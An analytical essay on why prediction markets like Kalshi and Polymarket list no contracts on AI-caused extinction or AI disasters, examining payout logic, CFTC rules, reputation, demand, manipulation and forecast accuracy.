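Reputation also gives exchanges a reason to list serious questions about AI. Alfred Lin, an investor who sits on Kalshi's board, calls prediction markets "basically truth machines". Roberts warns that the companies could lose this claim to seriousness if the public sees them as casinos. A contract on AI-caused extinction might look more respectable than one on whether Taylor Swift will get pregnant, but the exchange would need to explain why anyone should trust the price.

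Managers may also have given the subject little thought. A company whose customers mostly want to bet on football has little reason to have a lawyer work out the wording of an extinction contract. This reason is still commercial, but it doesn't involve fear of scandal, so a well-drafted proposal with enough interested traders might overcome it. If managers are afraid of bad headlines, better drafting won't help, and more traders would make the contract more conspicuous.

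## Which reason decides, tested on AI disasters that people survive

An extinction contract would be hard to pay out, legally risky and embarrassing for an exchange, so its absence alone doesn't show which problem matters most. A contract on a smaller disaster helps to separate these problems, because if an AI system killed 10,000 people, nearly everyone who had bet on the disaster would survive to collect.

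If the payment problem were decisive, exchanges would avoid listing markets on extinction but have no reason to avoid markets on smaller AI disasters. If US law were decisive, Kalshi might not list contracts on those smaller disasters, but they would probably appear on Polymarket's international site. If reputation and revenue were decisive, both companies might decline to list them, particularly if few people wanted to trade them.

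Neither company appears to list markets on AI disasters that people survive. Something other than the payment problem must therefore be keeping these markets off the exchanges, and it probably applies to extinction markets too.

### A draft contract

Suppose an exchange considers listing a contract on an AI disaster that people would survive. Each YES share pays $1 if an official inquiry finds by 31 December 2030 that an AI system caused at least 10,000 deaths. Otherwise, each NO share pays $1.

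If people survived an AI disaster, a dollar would be about as useful afterward as before, so traders who thought the disaster more likely would value a YES share more. Kalshi's staff or Polymarket's token voters could read an inquiry's report and pay the winners.

The four-year wait would put some traders off, but the exchange could shorten it to one year. Exchanges also accept much longer waits for some subjects. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* mentions a Kalshi contract on whether the average global temperature will pass 2°C above pre-industrial levels before 2050.

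### Proving that AI was the cause

Users of the play-money site Manifold have already written contracts like this one, and the contracts' rules show how hard it is to define the cause. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* counts deaths only if the AI was directly involved in the chain of events, for example by controlling a vehicle or telling staff that it was safe to proceed. Gradual effects, such as a recommendation system that worsens people's mental health, don't count unless an investigation attributes a specific number of deaths to that system.

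Resolving *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* also requires judging what would have happened without AI. A strike by AI-controlled military hardware counts only if its operators didn't intend it and it wouldn't have happened under manual control. A cyberattack counts only if it would have been impossible without AI. An official inquiry might not address these questions.

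The first market counts cumulative deaths from self-driving cars, while the second requires a single incident. Whether the draft contract adds up deaths from separate events could decide its result. If self-driving cars killed seven people a day worldwide, they would cause more than 10,000 deaths in four years, though no single day would look like a disaster.

Inquiries also take time. If the disaster happened in autumn 2030, investigators would probably still be working on 31 December, and the NO side would win. The exchange could allow three more years for the report, but it would then hold traders' deposits for seven years instead of four. If bonds paid 4% and the exchange paid no interest, even someone certain that no disaster would happen would want at least 24 cents to sell a YES share, up from 14.5 cents with a four-year wait.

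Exchanges often avoid such problems by paying on an institution's statement. Polymarket's *Hantavirus pandemic in 2026?* (2026) depends on how the World Health Organization (WHO) describes the virus. Another Polymarket contract, whose terms Struct reproduces, paid if, by the end of June 2025, NASA put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth at 5% or more, so traders didn't have to wait for an impact.

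AI doesn't seem to have an institution whose word traders would accept in the same way. The exchange would have to specify in advance whose inquiries count, and a government might be reluctant to blame a system it had bought. Still, Polymarket's voters have settled vaguer questions, including whether a jacket was a suit, so the difficulty of proving the cause probably isn't what keeps markets on AI disasters off that site.

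Lack of interest may matter more. The Manifold market *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident* is on whether a single such accident will kill at least 500 people before 2028. It stood at 21%, but only a handful of people had traded on it, with play money. One obscure market is weak evidence about demand, but it wouldn't encourage an exchange to pay a lawyer to draft a real-money version.

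### Routes through war and crime

A disaster that killed 10,000 people could involve a war, an attack or a crime, just as extinction could. Making the payment depend on an inquiry's report might help the exchange with the Special Rule. In its June proposal, the CFTC said that a contract on whether someone will commit murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court will convict the fraudster Bernard Madoff does not. The Madoff contract depends on a court's judgment, which is lawful, and an exchange could similarly argue that its contract depends on a lawful report.

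Another of the CFTC's examples weakens this argument. The agency said a contract would involve terrorism if it paid out when a cyberattack shut down New York's electricity for more than 24 hours and a US government agency attributed the attack to a state-sponsored or politically motivated group. Requiring an official finding didn't change the CFTC's view, because the attack also had to happen. The draft contract looks closer to this example than to Madoff's conviction, because an inquiry describes something that has already happened, whereas a conviction is an event in its own right.

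Listing the causes that count would be safer. The CFTC objected to a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, would be out of office by a certain date, because an assassin could trigger the payment. It accepted a version limited to causes such as electoral defeat, resignation and natural death. An exchange could likewise limit its contract to accidents in lawfully operated transport, medical and industrial systems.

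This accident-only version would exclude AI-controlled weapons and deliberate attacks, but it would still cover a risk that hospitals and regulators care about. Courts and investigators would still exist to decide whether an accident qualified. Similar limits weaken an extinction contract more, because they remove the scenarios most buyers have in mind.

The exchange could also list a contract on total deaths over a long period. The CFTC had few objections to contracts on crime rates across a general area, because they don't reward any particular crime. A contract on the number of deaths that a government attributes to AI each year would be similar, if a government published such a figure.

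The law therefore makes a broad contract on AI disasters risky for Kalshi but leaves room for a narrow one, such as a contract on accidental faults in hospital software. Until the new rule takes effect, a cautious lawyer might still worry about the old wording of Rule 40.11, which covers contracts that merely "relate to" war or crime. But an accidental software fault has little to do with either.

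### Profiting from deaths

Kalshi says it doesn't list markets "directly tied to death", which would exclude any contract with a death toll in its terms. But Kalshi could measure a disaster by something other than deaths. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported in June 2026 that Kalshi had a contract on whether the WHO would declare hantavirus an international public-health emergency. Many deaths might lead to that declaration, but the payout depends on whether the WHO makes it.

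Kalshi could base AI disaster contracts on the cost of property damage or the length of a power cut. But the search of both exchanges found no contracts on physical damage from AI either, so Kalshi's policy on death only partly explains the missing markets.

People have bet heavily on other grim subjects. Mother Jones' *Polymarket's Hot New Bet* (2026) reports that Polymarket users bet nearly $3 million in four days on whether there would be a hantavirus pandemic, after an outbreak on a cruise ship killed three people. It adds that people were betting on the number of Covid-19 deaths as early as April 2020, when such bets were illegal. The Intercept (2025) includes mass famine in Gaza among the subjects that Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet on.

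Bets on clinical trials are perhaps the closest comparison to bets on AI accidents, because they let people profit when a new technology fails the people it is meant to help. NPR's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* (2026) quotes a father named Pederson, who says bettors shouldn't be hoping for an experimental medicine to fail "just to earn a buck". According to the article, there is a ban on contracts about trials whose subjects are all minors, but this could change. If exchanges are willing to list the failure of a cancer drug, they seem to have little reason to refuse to list the failure of a medical AI.

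### Causing harm or letting it happen

A trader who bought 100,000 YES shares in the draft contract at 5 cents would spend $5,000. If the disaster happened, the trader would collect $100,000, for a profit of $95,000. Few people could cause an AI disaster on this scale, and they would be risking prison for a modest sum.

A trader could more easily let a disaster happen than cause one. An engineer who discovered a dangerous fault in a hospital's AI system could report it, or buy YES shares and keep quiet. The CFTC raised a similar concern about assassination contracts, saying that an expert who learns of a plot should alert the authorities instead of trading.

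Polymarket's contracts on the Los Angeles fires, which directly killed 31 people, raised similar worries about arson. Pietruska quotes a user who answered one such warning by saying that many markets are too big for an average person to influence. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, later told CBS News that the company had offered only a few small markets, chosen because they seemed the most informative and least risky.

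The size of the market limits the incentive. Winners' profits come from the losers' stakes, so nobody can win more than the holders of NO shares have put in. On a thinly traded contract, a large order for YES shares would also push up their price and reduce the profit. An employee who expected a disaster at a publicly traded AI company could probably make more by betting against its stock.

This might not satisfy a regulator. When the CFTC objected to contracts on fights between athletes, it said such contracts could harm the culture of sport even if nobody was likely to start a fight for money. An exchange that listed an AI-disaster contract would also face accusations after every serious accident, whether or not a trader was involved.

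The members of the inquiry that settles the contract would have incentives of their own. They would know the findings before anyone else, and if the death toll were close to 10,000, they could decide which side won by including or excluding a few uncertain cases.

The contract could also give an AI company another reason to prevent disasters, since a company that held NO shares would lose money if its systems caused one. However, the company might buy the shares mainly to lower the price of YES and make its products look safe. The CFTC had a similar worry about contracts on terrorism, where people planning an attack could buy NO shares to mislead the authorities.

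Early rain insurance had a milder version of this problem, because people can't cause rain as easily as they can cause AI accidents. Pietruska describes people in the 1920s who insured other people's businesses against rain and hoped for rain. Insurers later required customers to show an insurable interest, meaning that they would lose something themselves if it rained. Prediction markets have no such requirement.

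### The more a contract can pay, the more someone could gain from the disaster

Nobody could spend a payout after extinction, so the payment problem also removes the incentive to cause extinction for the payout.

As before, a YES share is worth *q* × *u* dollars before interest, where *q* is the chance of the disaster and *u* is how useful a dollar is afterwards. Someone who buys the share at price *p* and then causes the disaster gains *u* − *p*. The table uses *q* = 10% and *p* = 5 cents.

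| Disaster | Usefulness of a dollar afterwards | Value of a YES share | Gain per share from causing the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 1 | 10¢ | 95¢ |
| Collapse of most economies | 0.2 | 2¢ | 15¢ |
| Human extinction | 0 | 0¢ | −5¢ |

An exchange can't make a YES share worth holding to the end without also rewarding anyone able to cause the disaster, because both depend on how useful the payout would be afterward. A trader in an extinction contract could still profit by causing a scare and selling shares before the deadline, but that wouldn't require killing anyone.

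The closer a disaster comes to extinction, the less a contract on it can pay. It is only partly true that the legal and moral objections grow stronger as a disaster becomes more survivable, because people survive most hurricanes and earthquakes, and Pietruska found dozens of Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on such disasters.

Objections seem to depend more on whether somebody could cause the disaster and whether its victims are in the news than on how many people survive. Nobody can start an earthquake to win a bet. Pietruska notes that Kalshi's long-term climate contracts have had almost no media attention, whereas critics quickly condemned Polymarket's wildfire contracts. The Special Rule doesn't depend on the number of survivors either.

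Exchanges could therefore list contracts on large, accidental disasters that an official body can confirm. The hantavirus contracts fit this description, and so would an AI contract that covered only accidents.

### What exchanges and bookmakers have offered

Bookmakers have taken bets on the end of the world. In December 2012, when some people believed that the Maya calendar predicted the end on the 21st, the Australian bookmaker Sportsbet offered odds both for and against it. Scoop's *Punter Bets $150 That the World Will End* reports that the largest bet on the world ending was $150, which would have returned $75,150, or $501 for each dollar staked. These odds imply a chance of about 0.2%. A bet on survival returned $1.001 for each dollar, so a customer had to stake $1,000 to win $1.

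Sportsbet's spokesman joked that if one person was left at the company, they would do their best to pay the winners. News & Review's *Armageddon unfiltered* lists similarly light-hearted odds, partly from the British bookmaker William Hill, including 1,000-1 for war, 50,000-1 for an asteroid and 1,000,000-1 for an act of God.

The payment problem didn't stop Sportsbet, partly because a bookmaker can take the other side of a bet itself. It can accept a customer's $150 without finding another customer willing to tie up a large deposit for a tiny return. The bet was also a joke about a prophecy that few people believed. A similar joke about AI would be riskier because some leading researchers think AI could cause human extinction.

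Polymarket has offered contracts on less serious threats from space. In its *1 megaton meteor strike in 2026?*, a YES share pays if a meteor explodes in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a million tons of TNT, and Polymarket uses NASA's records as the main source for settling the contract. The company has also offered contracts on wars that could harm its customers. In *Dear Polymarket*, Edelstein (2025) urged the company to remove a contract on an American civil war, warning that the contract could in theory help tear the country apart. According to The New Republic's *Prediction Markets Are Eroding Our Civic Soul*, the contract on the exact date of American strikes on Iran was among the most heavily traded in Polymarket's history.

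The Special Rule doesn't apply to Sportsbet or Polymarket's international site, so the table shows whether the rule could apply to each contract if a regulated exchange listed it.

| Contract or bet | Could winners use the money? | Could the Special Rule reach it? | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hantavirus pandemic in 2026 (Polymarket) | Yes | Unlikely, unless a deliberate release counts | Price fell from 19% to 5% by June, with about $14 million traded | Scientific American |
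| Hantavirus emergency in 2026 (Kalshi) | Yes | Unlikely, for the same reason | Listed at 7% in June | Scientific American |
| NASA gives asteroid 2024 YR4 a 5% chance of impact (Polymarket) | Yes | No | Ran until June 2025, with $251,000 traded | Struct |
| 1-megaton meteor in 2026 (Polymarket) | Yes | No | Listed at 2%, with $116,343 traded | Polymarket |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 (Polymarket) | Yes | Possibly, because arson is a crime | Drew over $1.2 million in bets despite criticism | Pietruska |
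| American civil war (Polymarket) | Probably | Yes, as war | Listed in September 2025 despite a call to remove it | Edelstein |
| Date of US strikes on Iran (Polymarket) | Yes | Yes, as war | Paid out after $529 million of trading | The New Republic |
| Nuclear detonation in 2026 (Polymarket) | In most cases | Yes, as war or terrorism | Removed within hours | *Everything is gambling now* |
| End of the world, December 2012 (Sportsbet) | No | Possibly, because war could be the cause | Took small bets on both sides | Scoop |

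Neither the ability to pay winners nor the law explains these cases well. Sportsbet took bets it couldn't have paid, and Polymarket kept contracts on war but removed one on a nuclear detonation.

### Which explanation fits each kind of exchange

Fear for its reputation and revenue best explains why Kalshi lists no markets on AI-caused extinction, and the law adds to its caution. The company has told lawmakers that it doesn't offer death markets, and it needs their support to protect its sports business. That would be enough to keep it from listing markets on human extinction or contracts that depend on a death toll. It doesn't explain why Kalshi also lists no markets on AI accidents measured by property damage, for which lack of demand is a more likely reason.

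Lack of demand best explains why Polymarket's international site has no contracts on smaller AI disasters. The site lists contracts on wars and epidemics, so neither American law nor a general dislike of grim subjects can explain the gap. Traders took up the hantavirus contracts after an outbreak was already in the news. By contrast, no single accident directly caused by AI had yet killed or injured large numbers of people, according to the description of Manifold's 500-death market. Lack of demand could also explain the missing extinction contract, although Polymarket may also be more afraid of scandal after removing its nuclear contract.

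A serious AI accident would test this explanation. If one killed dozens of people and Polymarket opened contracts on further accidents within days, that would suggest demand had been missing. If traders asked for such contracts and Polymarket opened none, fear of scandal would be the more likely reason.

The new CFTC rule will provide another test in 2027. If Kalshi then lists an AI contract that covers only accidents, the old wording probably mattered more than it now appears. If an exchange files an extinction contract and withdraws it after receiving the CFTC's written concerns, that would be direct evidence for the legal explanation. The payment explanation would gain support if both companies list a range of AI disasters but still refuse extinction, especially if they tell users who propose it that the winners could never collect.

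## Whether a real-money price on AI extinction would tell us anything

The lack of contracts on AI extinction is a real loss if their prices would have given officials, researchers and journalists a daily estimate of the risk. But the prices might have had so little to do with the risk that nobody should have used them.

### The case that something has been lost

In 2007, Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars published a statement that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", as Asterisk recounts. The usual argument is that the chance of profit gives people a reason to look for information others have missed, while careless traders lose money and so have less influence on prices. A market price also changes as soon as news arrives, whereas a survey of AI researchers may be months old by the time anyone reads it.

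Kalshi's contracts on US interest rates show how quickly a price can respond to news. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a working paper in a Federal Reserve series, tracks the contract on a rate cut in July 2025. The implied chance of a cut rose to 25% after remarks by two Federal Reserve governors, then fell after a strong employment report. The New York Federal Reserve publishes its survey of professional forecasters on the same subject only about every six weeks. An extinction contract that worked equally well would show within hours whether traders thought a new model or a new safety law had changed the risk.

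There is also evidence that money makes forecasters put their own preferences aside. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymised records from Kalshi to study who set its prices before the 2024 presidential election. Kalshi's traders were very different from the electorate: 86% were male and half were under 30. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted.

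Forecasters with no money at stake can be less detached. Crane and Strumpf cite research showing that Republican economists predict higher growth when a Republican is president, and that these forecasts are less accurate. People who publish estimates of AI risk may have similar biases, since many work for AI companies or campaign against them, and they lose no money if their estimates are wrong.

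The US regulator accepts much of this argument. In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC said that market prices "offer informational value" about the probability of an event. In support, it quoted Diercks and colleagues, who wrote that Kalshi's prices may sometimes reflect the range of plausible macroeconomic outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives do. The CFTC replaced the word "macroeconomic" with an ellipsis, which makes the finding seem to cover every kind of event. The researchers had tested Kalshi on inflation, unemployment and interest rates, all of which the government publishes on a fixed schedule.

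### Real money compared with play money and surveys

If betting real money makes prices accurate, real-money markets should predict more accurately than play-money markets. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) tested this on 208 American football games in autumn 2003. It used prices from noon on the day of each game on TradeSports, where people bet real money, and NewsFutures, where people bet play money and those with the most could bid for a few prizes.

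The average error, measured as the probability given to the losing team, was 0.439 on TradeSports and 0.436 on NewsFutures, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. One of the researchers worked for NewsFutures, but the method left little room for favouritism because both sites priced the same games at the same time.

The researchers suggested that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people a stronger reason to do research, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. On a play-money site, the only way to become rich is to forecast well. Some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

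Football may be a poor test of the value of research, because the news media already cover every team in detail. Later comparisons again found no significant difference in accuracy for North American team sports, but real-money markets were significantly more accurate in predicting the daily direction of the Dow Jones share index and the outcomes of a small, mixed set of events that included tennis, golf and politics. This is the best direct evidence that play-money markets are an imperfect substitute, though it comes from few events and from exchanges much smaller than today's.

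Recent comparisons do not settle the question. Hypermind (2026), a play-money site that gives small cash prizes to its best traders, compared itself with Polymarket and Kalshi using the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Hypermind scored 0.119 over 1,141 of its own markets. After adjusting for its mix of topics, it put Polymarket at 0.155 and Kalshi at 0.151.

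Hypermind has a stake in the result and concedes that the comparison is only suggestive. The three sites rarely asked the same question. Hypermind also averaged its own scores over each market's life but took the other two sites' scores from the midpoint. Asterisk tried to compare real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus, but gave up because too few questions overlapped.

Comparisons with surveys and expert panels are also mixed. Diercks and colleagues found that Kalshi's median forecast of headline inflation was off by an average of 0.063 percentage points on the day of the announcement, compared with 0.081 for the Bloomberg survey of economists. The two were statistically indistinguishable on unemployment and on inflation excluding food and energy. Kalshi's median forecast on the eve of interest-rate decisions was always correct, but its advantage over the futures market came from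 a single meeting in September 2024.

In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski found the opposite for central banks. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, a company with a panel of professional forecasters, and compared the panel with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate meetings in the United States, Europe, Britain and Japan. The panel's average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.102, and Polymarket's was 0.126.

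The strongest result for real money comes from the 2024 election. Crane and Strumpf found that four markets without tight betting limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185 on the presidential race, where lower is better, while three models based on opinion polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. These scores cover only one event, however. Someone who gave Donald Trump a 59% chance every day would have scored 0.168 because he won, and 0.348 if he had lost. The markets' better scores in most of the Senate comparisons are more persuasive. In 24 contests for the House of Representatives, where Kalshi's contracts attracted less than $250,000 in total, a polling model beat the market.

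| Comparison | Events | Measure (lower is better) | Real money | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servan-Schreiber and colleagues | 208 football games | Average error | 0.439 | 0.436 (play money) |
| Diercks and colleagues | US headline inflation | Average error, percentage points | 0.063 | 0.081 (survey of economists) |
| Crane and Strumpf | 2024 presidential race | Brier score | 0.166–0.185 | 0.241–0.252 (polling models) |
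| Crane and Strumpf | 24 House races in 2024 | Brier score | 0.241 | 0.192 (polling model) |
| Karvetski | 25 central bank meetings | Brier score | 0.126 | 0.102 (expert panel) |
| Hypermind | Mostly politics and economics | Brier score | 0.151–0.155 | 0.119 (play money) |

Real money seems to help when it attracts many active traders, but a good panel or play-money site can often come close without it. The differences in the table are small compared with the range of informed estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction, which runs from nearly zero to well over 50%. A method that narrowed that range even slightly would be valuable. But traders survived every event in the table and could spend their winnings, which would not be true of extinction.

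### Unlikely and distant events

Prices become less reliable when an event is far off. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, studied 1,787 markets on the former betting exchange Intrade, with more than 500,000 trades. They compared each price with how often events trading at that price happened.

Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were therefore too close to 50 cents, which economists call long-shot bias because it makes unlikely events look more likely than they are. The bias was worse in politics, where events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9% of the time. It was also worse when more than 100 days remained.

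Page and Clemen attribute part of this to traders preferring money now to money later. Suppose traders would need $1.10 at the end of the contract to give up $1 today. If the YES price is 20 cents, buying YES is worthwhile only to those who put the chance above 22%, and buying NO only to those who put it below 12%, so everyone in between stays out. That range extends 8 points below the price but only 2 points above it, so the market loses more of the people who would have pushed the price down.

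One of the study's results helps the other side. Page and Clemen found no clear bias at prices very close to 0 or 100 cents, although their theory predicted one. They suspected that the few people who trade at such prices have other motives, such as enjoying a gamble or sending a signal. Their method also pooled prices up to 10 cents apart, which is probably too coarse to show whether a price of 2 cents means a risk of 2% or 0.5%.

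Diercks and colleagues also found that few people traded Kalshi's contracts on very high or very low interest rates, so the last price was sometimes out of date. Another problem they found is that Kalshi's prices can't fall below 1 cent, so a risk of one in a thousand looks the same as a risk of one in a hundred.

In 2025, Kalshi prices implied a much higher chance of severe inflation or a shrinking economy than surveys of forecasters did, possibly because traders will pay extra for a share that pays out in bad times, when they need the money most. The price of an extinction contract would be distorted the other way, and so be too low, because its YES shares would pay out when money is useless.

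A low price can also be far too low. Asterisk describes a Kalshi contract on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 Covid cases in the last week of December 2021. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the contract traded at 3 cents, and it settled as YES. One such miss proves little, because about three in every hundred events priced at 3 cents should happen. But Kalshi's Covid contracts attracted only about $8,000 each, and Asterisk reports several big misses among them.

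More money might make an extinction market more accurate. Asterisk found that among contracts lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, while among shorter ones there was no significant relationship. This gives some support to people who want a large, real-money extinction market, but it also means a small one would be a poor guide, and an extinction contract would probably be small.

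Researchers could test the accuracy of long-shot prices by collecting real-money contracts that lasted over a year and started at 2 cents. Out of 300 such contracts, about 6 should pay YES if the price is right, and about 3 if the true chance is 1%. But even if the true chance is 2%, luck alone would produce 3 or fewer about one time in seven. Researchers would need well over a thousand contracts to be confident that a 2-cent price reflects a 2% risk rather than a 1% risk, and the result would apply only to events that people survive.

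### Forecasts that nobody can correct

Traders and forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. For extinction, they can only ever learn that it hasn't happened yet.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance every year that AI will cause extinction in the coming year, and another always gives 10%. After each year that humanity survives, the first receives a Brier score of 0.000001 and the second a score of 0.01. Lower Brier scores are better, and nobody would be alive to calculate them after an extinction, so the first forecaster does better in every year that can be scored.

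If the second forecaster is right, the chance of surviving ten years is about 35%. If people do survive, the forecaster who underestimated the risk a hundredfold will have scored better in all ten years. A market has the same problem, since a trader who sold YES shares every year would have a perfect record. People who made careless claims would therefore lose money only if they had exaggerated the risk.

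Play-money forecasters don't get corrective feedback on extinction either, and they couldn't enjoy their points afterward, but they give up less by being honest. A Metaculus user who raises an estimate from 5% to 10% risks a slightly worse score, while a trader who acts on the same belief has to spend real money on shares that can never pay out usable dollars. Real-money markets normally make up for this by rewarding research. But research into extinction earns nothing when the contract resolves, so a trader who wants a profit does better to predict what other traders will believe next month.

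Supporters of an extinction market could argue that the chance to resell shares gives traders enough reason to study the risk, just as investors study companies that may not pay a dividend for decades. The comparison is imperfect because shareholders can hope that someone will eventually receive the dividends, while the last holder of a YES share on extinction always ends up with nothing worth having.

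A laboratory experiment could show whether the chance to resell a contract is enough to make its price informative. Each participant would get a private clue about whether the experimenter had drawn a red or a black ball, and the group would trade a contract that pays if the ball is red. In the first set of sessions, the winners would collect as usual. In the second, everyone would lose all their money if the ball was red, including any they had kept out of the market. A third set would use points instead of money.

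If the price in the second set still rose when the clues pointed to red, real-money markets could provide information about an outcome in which nobody gets paid. If that price didn't respond to the clues but the price in the points market did, play money would be the better tool for this kind of question. The experiment couldn't reproduce a market that lasts for years, but it would test the main assumption the two sides disagree on.

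### How cheaply someone could move the price

AI companies, campaigners and short-term speculators could all have reasons to move the price of an extinction contract. There is some evidence that ordinary prediction markets can withstand manipulation. Page and Clemen summarise several experiments in which prices recovered from attempts to manipulate them, along with a model in which manipulators make prices more accurate because they attract better-informed traders who want to take their money. They also mention a study that reported successful manipulation of the Iowa Electronic Markets.

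Manipulation can be hard to recognise at the time. Crane and Strumpf recount that Rajiv Sethi, the economist who commented on the Second Coming contract, suggested in 2024 that a large trader was probably manipulating Polymarket's election prices in favour of Trump. Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

Prices recover from manipulation when somebody can profit by correcting them. If a campaign pushes its candidate's price from 40 to 50 cents, anyone who still thinks 40 is right can buy NO shares and expect to make 10 cents on each. An extinction contract has this protection only against prices that are too high, because nobody would be alive to collect on YES shares after extinction.

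If a campaigner pushes the YES price up to 30 cents, other traders can buy NO shares at 70 cents and make a good profit if the world survives, so the high price probably won't last long unless the campaigner keeps spending. An AI company that wants a reassuring figure could offer 100,000 YES shares at 1 cent each. To correct that price, someone who thinks the risk is 10% would have to buy shares that will never pay them anything they can use. Few people would do that except to resell the shares or to make a point.

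Holding the offer open would cost the company at most about $15,800, less than many companies spend on a single advertisement. The company would deposit $99,000 and get back $100,000 after four years if humanity survived, while the same money in a bond at 4% interest would have grown to about $115,800.

The calculation shows that a low price in a thin extinction market would be weak evidence even of what traders believed. A company might not try to manipulate the price, and exchange rules might deter one that wanted to.

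With an exchange's permission, researchers could test how long price manipulation lasts by placing randomly timed buy and sell orders in small, long-running contracts and recording how long each price took to return to its earlier level. Some contracts, such as the one on the Second Coming, have almost worthless YES shares. If their prices recovered as quickly from a push down as from a push up, the worry that someone could cheaply lower a price to reassure people would be exaggerated.

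### Trading by people who work at AI companies

Employees of AI companies have some of the best information about AI risk because they see test results and near misses before the public does. If they could trade on an extinction contract, a sudden rise in its price might be the first public sign of trouble.

Astral Codex Ten makes the general argument that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want accurate information. It describes a Polymarket contract on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize in which a large bet on the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado raised her price from 4% to 73% twelve hours before the announcement, and she won. The bettor may have found a draft of the announcement in a hidden part of the Nobel website. Another trader was right on 22 of 23 contracts about Google's most-searched people and made $1 million, which the column takes as a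 sign that the trader worked at Google.

A criminal case over the capture of Nicolás Maduro shows the danger of insider betting. Just before US forces seized the Venezuelan president in a secret operation in January 2026, someone bet $32,000 on Polymarket that he would be captured. Prosecutors later charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, with using classified information to make more than $400,000 from bets on the capture, according to ABC News' *Special forces soldier who won $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). Van Dyke pleaded not guilty.

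Van Dyke, the soldier who bet on Maduro's capture, helped plan the operation, according to Fisher (2026), *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet was insider trading*. The legal argument is partly about whether the Commodity Exchange Act covers the contracts at all. Prosecutors say it does, because contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" and therefore count as swaps, a type of derivative (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). A judge had set a trial for December, but at the start of that month Van Dyke was still contesting the plan to hold it in New York (ABC News, 2026, *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*).

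If the charges are true, the bets carried accurate information. But anyone who recognised them as a sign of an imminent raid could have warned Maduro, and soldiers might have died. An insider's trade becomes more like a leak as it becomes more useful to the public.

AI companies have fewer secrets that would endanger lives if leaked than militaries do, and the public has a stronger claim to know about a dangerous system than about a military operation. An anonymous trade might also be safer for an employee who fears losing a job. But a price is a poor way to deliver a warning. If YES shares in an extinction contract rose from 3 to 6 cents, outsiders couldn't tell which company was involved, what had gone wrong, or whether a trader just needed cash. A regulator could do much more with a two-page report from the same employee.

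Insiders would also know less than they did in the Nobel and Maduro cases. In both of those, somebody had already made a decision, and anyone who learned of it could be nearly certain of the result. Nobody at an AI company has that kind of knowledge about human extinction. An employee might know that a model had failed a safety test, but a trade on that knowledge would mostly be a bet on how other people would react to the news, because the failure would be a good reason to expect a public scare and only a slight reason to change an estimate of extinction.

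An employee who held YES shares would also profit if the test result leaked in its most frightening form. Contracts on model releases and AI accidents create bad incentives too, but insiders at least know something about the events that settle them.

Those contracts offer a way to test the claim that insider trading informs the public. After an AI company discloses an incident, investigators could compare the date staff learned of it with the time-stamped trades. If prices moved days before the disclosure, and by enough for outsiders to notice, that would be evidence for the claim. If insiders made large profits while prices barely moved until the last few hours, the market would mainly have rewarded leaks. The evidence in the Maduro case might allow a similar comparison for a military secret.

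### How people would read a low price

An extinction contract would probably trade at a few cents, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Many people would read a price of 2 cents as a 2% chance of extinction. Journalists have already misread Polymarket's much simpler contract on an AI bubble.

The people most likely to quote the figure are those it helps. An AI company opposing a safety law could say that traders with real money at stake put the risk at only 2%. This would sound more scientific than a quotation from one of its executives. Critics could reply that interest rates and unusable winnings distort the price, but that explanation would be hard to fit into a news report.

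How often people cite a market doesn't depend much on its accuracy, so an exchange's fame is a poor reason to trust its prices. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports an analysis by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 contracts on the 2024 elections. By their measure, 67% of Polymarket's forecasts were correct, compared with 78% of Kalshi's, and PredictIt did better than both despite being much smaller, but Polymarket was the most widely cited of the three. The ranking depends on the method, however. Crane and Strumpf used Brier scores on a different set of contests and found that PredictIt did worse than the larger markets on the presidential race.

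A low price might not reassure everyone. Few people would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing, and a 2% chance of extinction amounts to more than 160 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Campaigners for stricter rules could cite the same price as a reason for alarm. If the exchange paid no interest, the price might be high enough to frighten people for no good reason.

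The public might also ignore the price. In January 2026, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that news articles about protests in Iran didn't mention a $6 million contract on whether Khamenei would lose power, although readers would obviously want to know. Asterisk says that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts in more than ten years, with very little effect on institutions. If officials overlook good forecasts about ordinary events, a doubtful one about extinction may do little harm.

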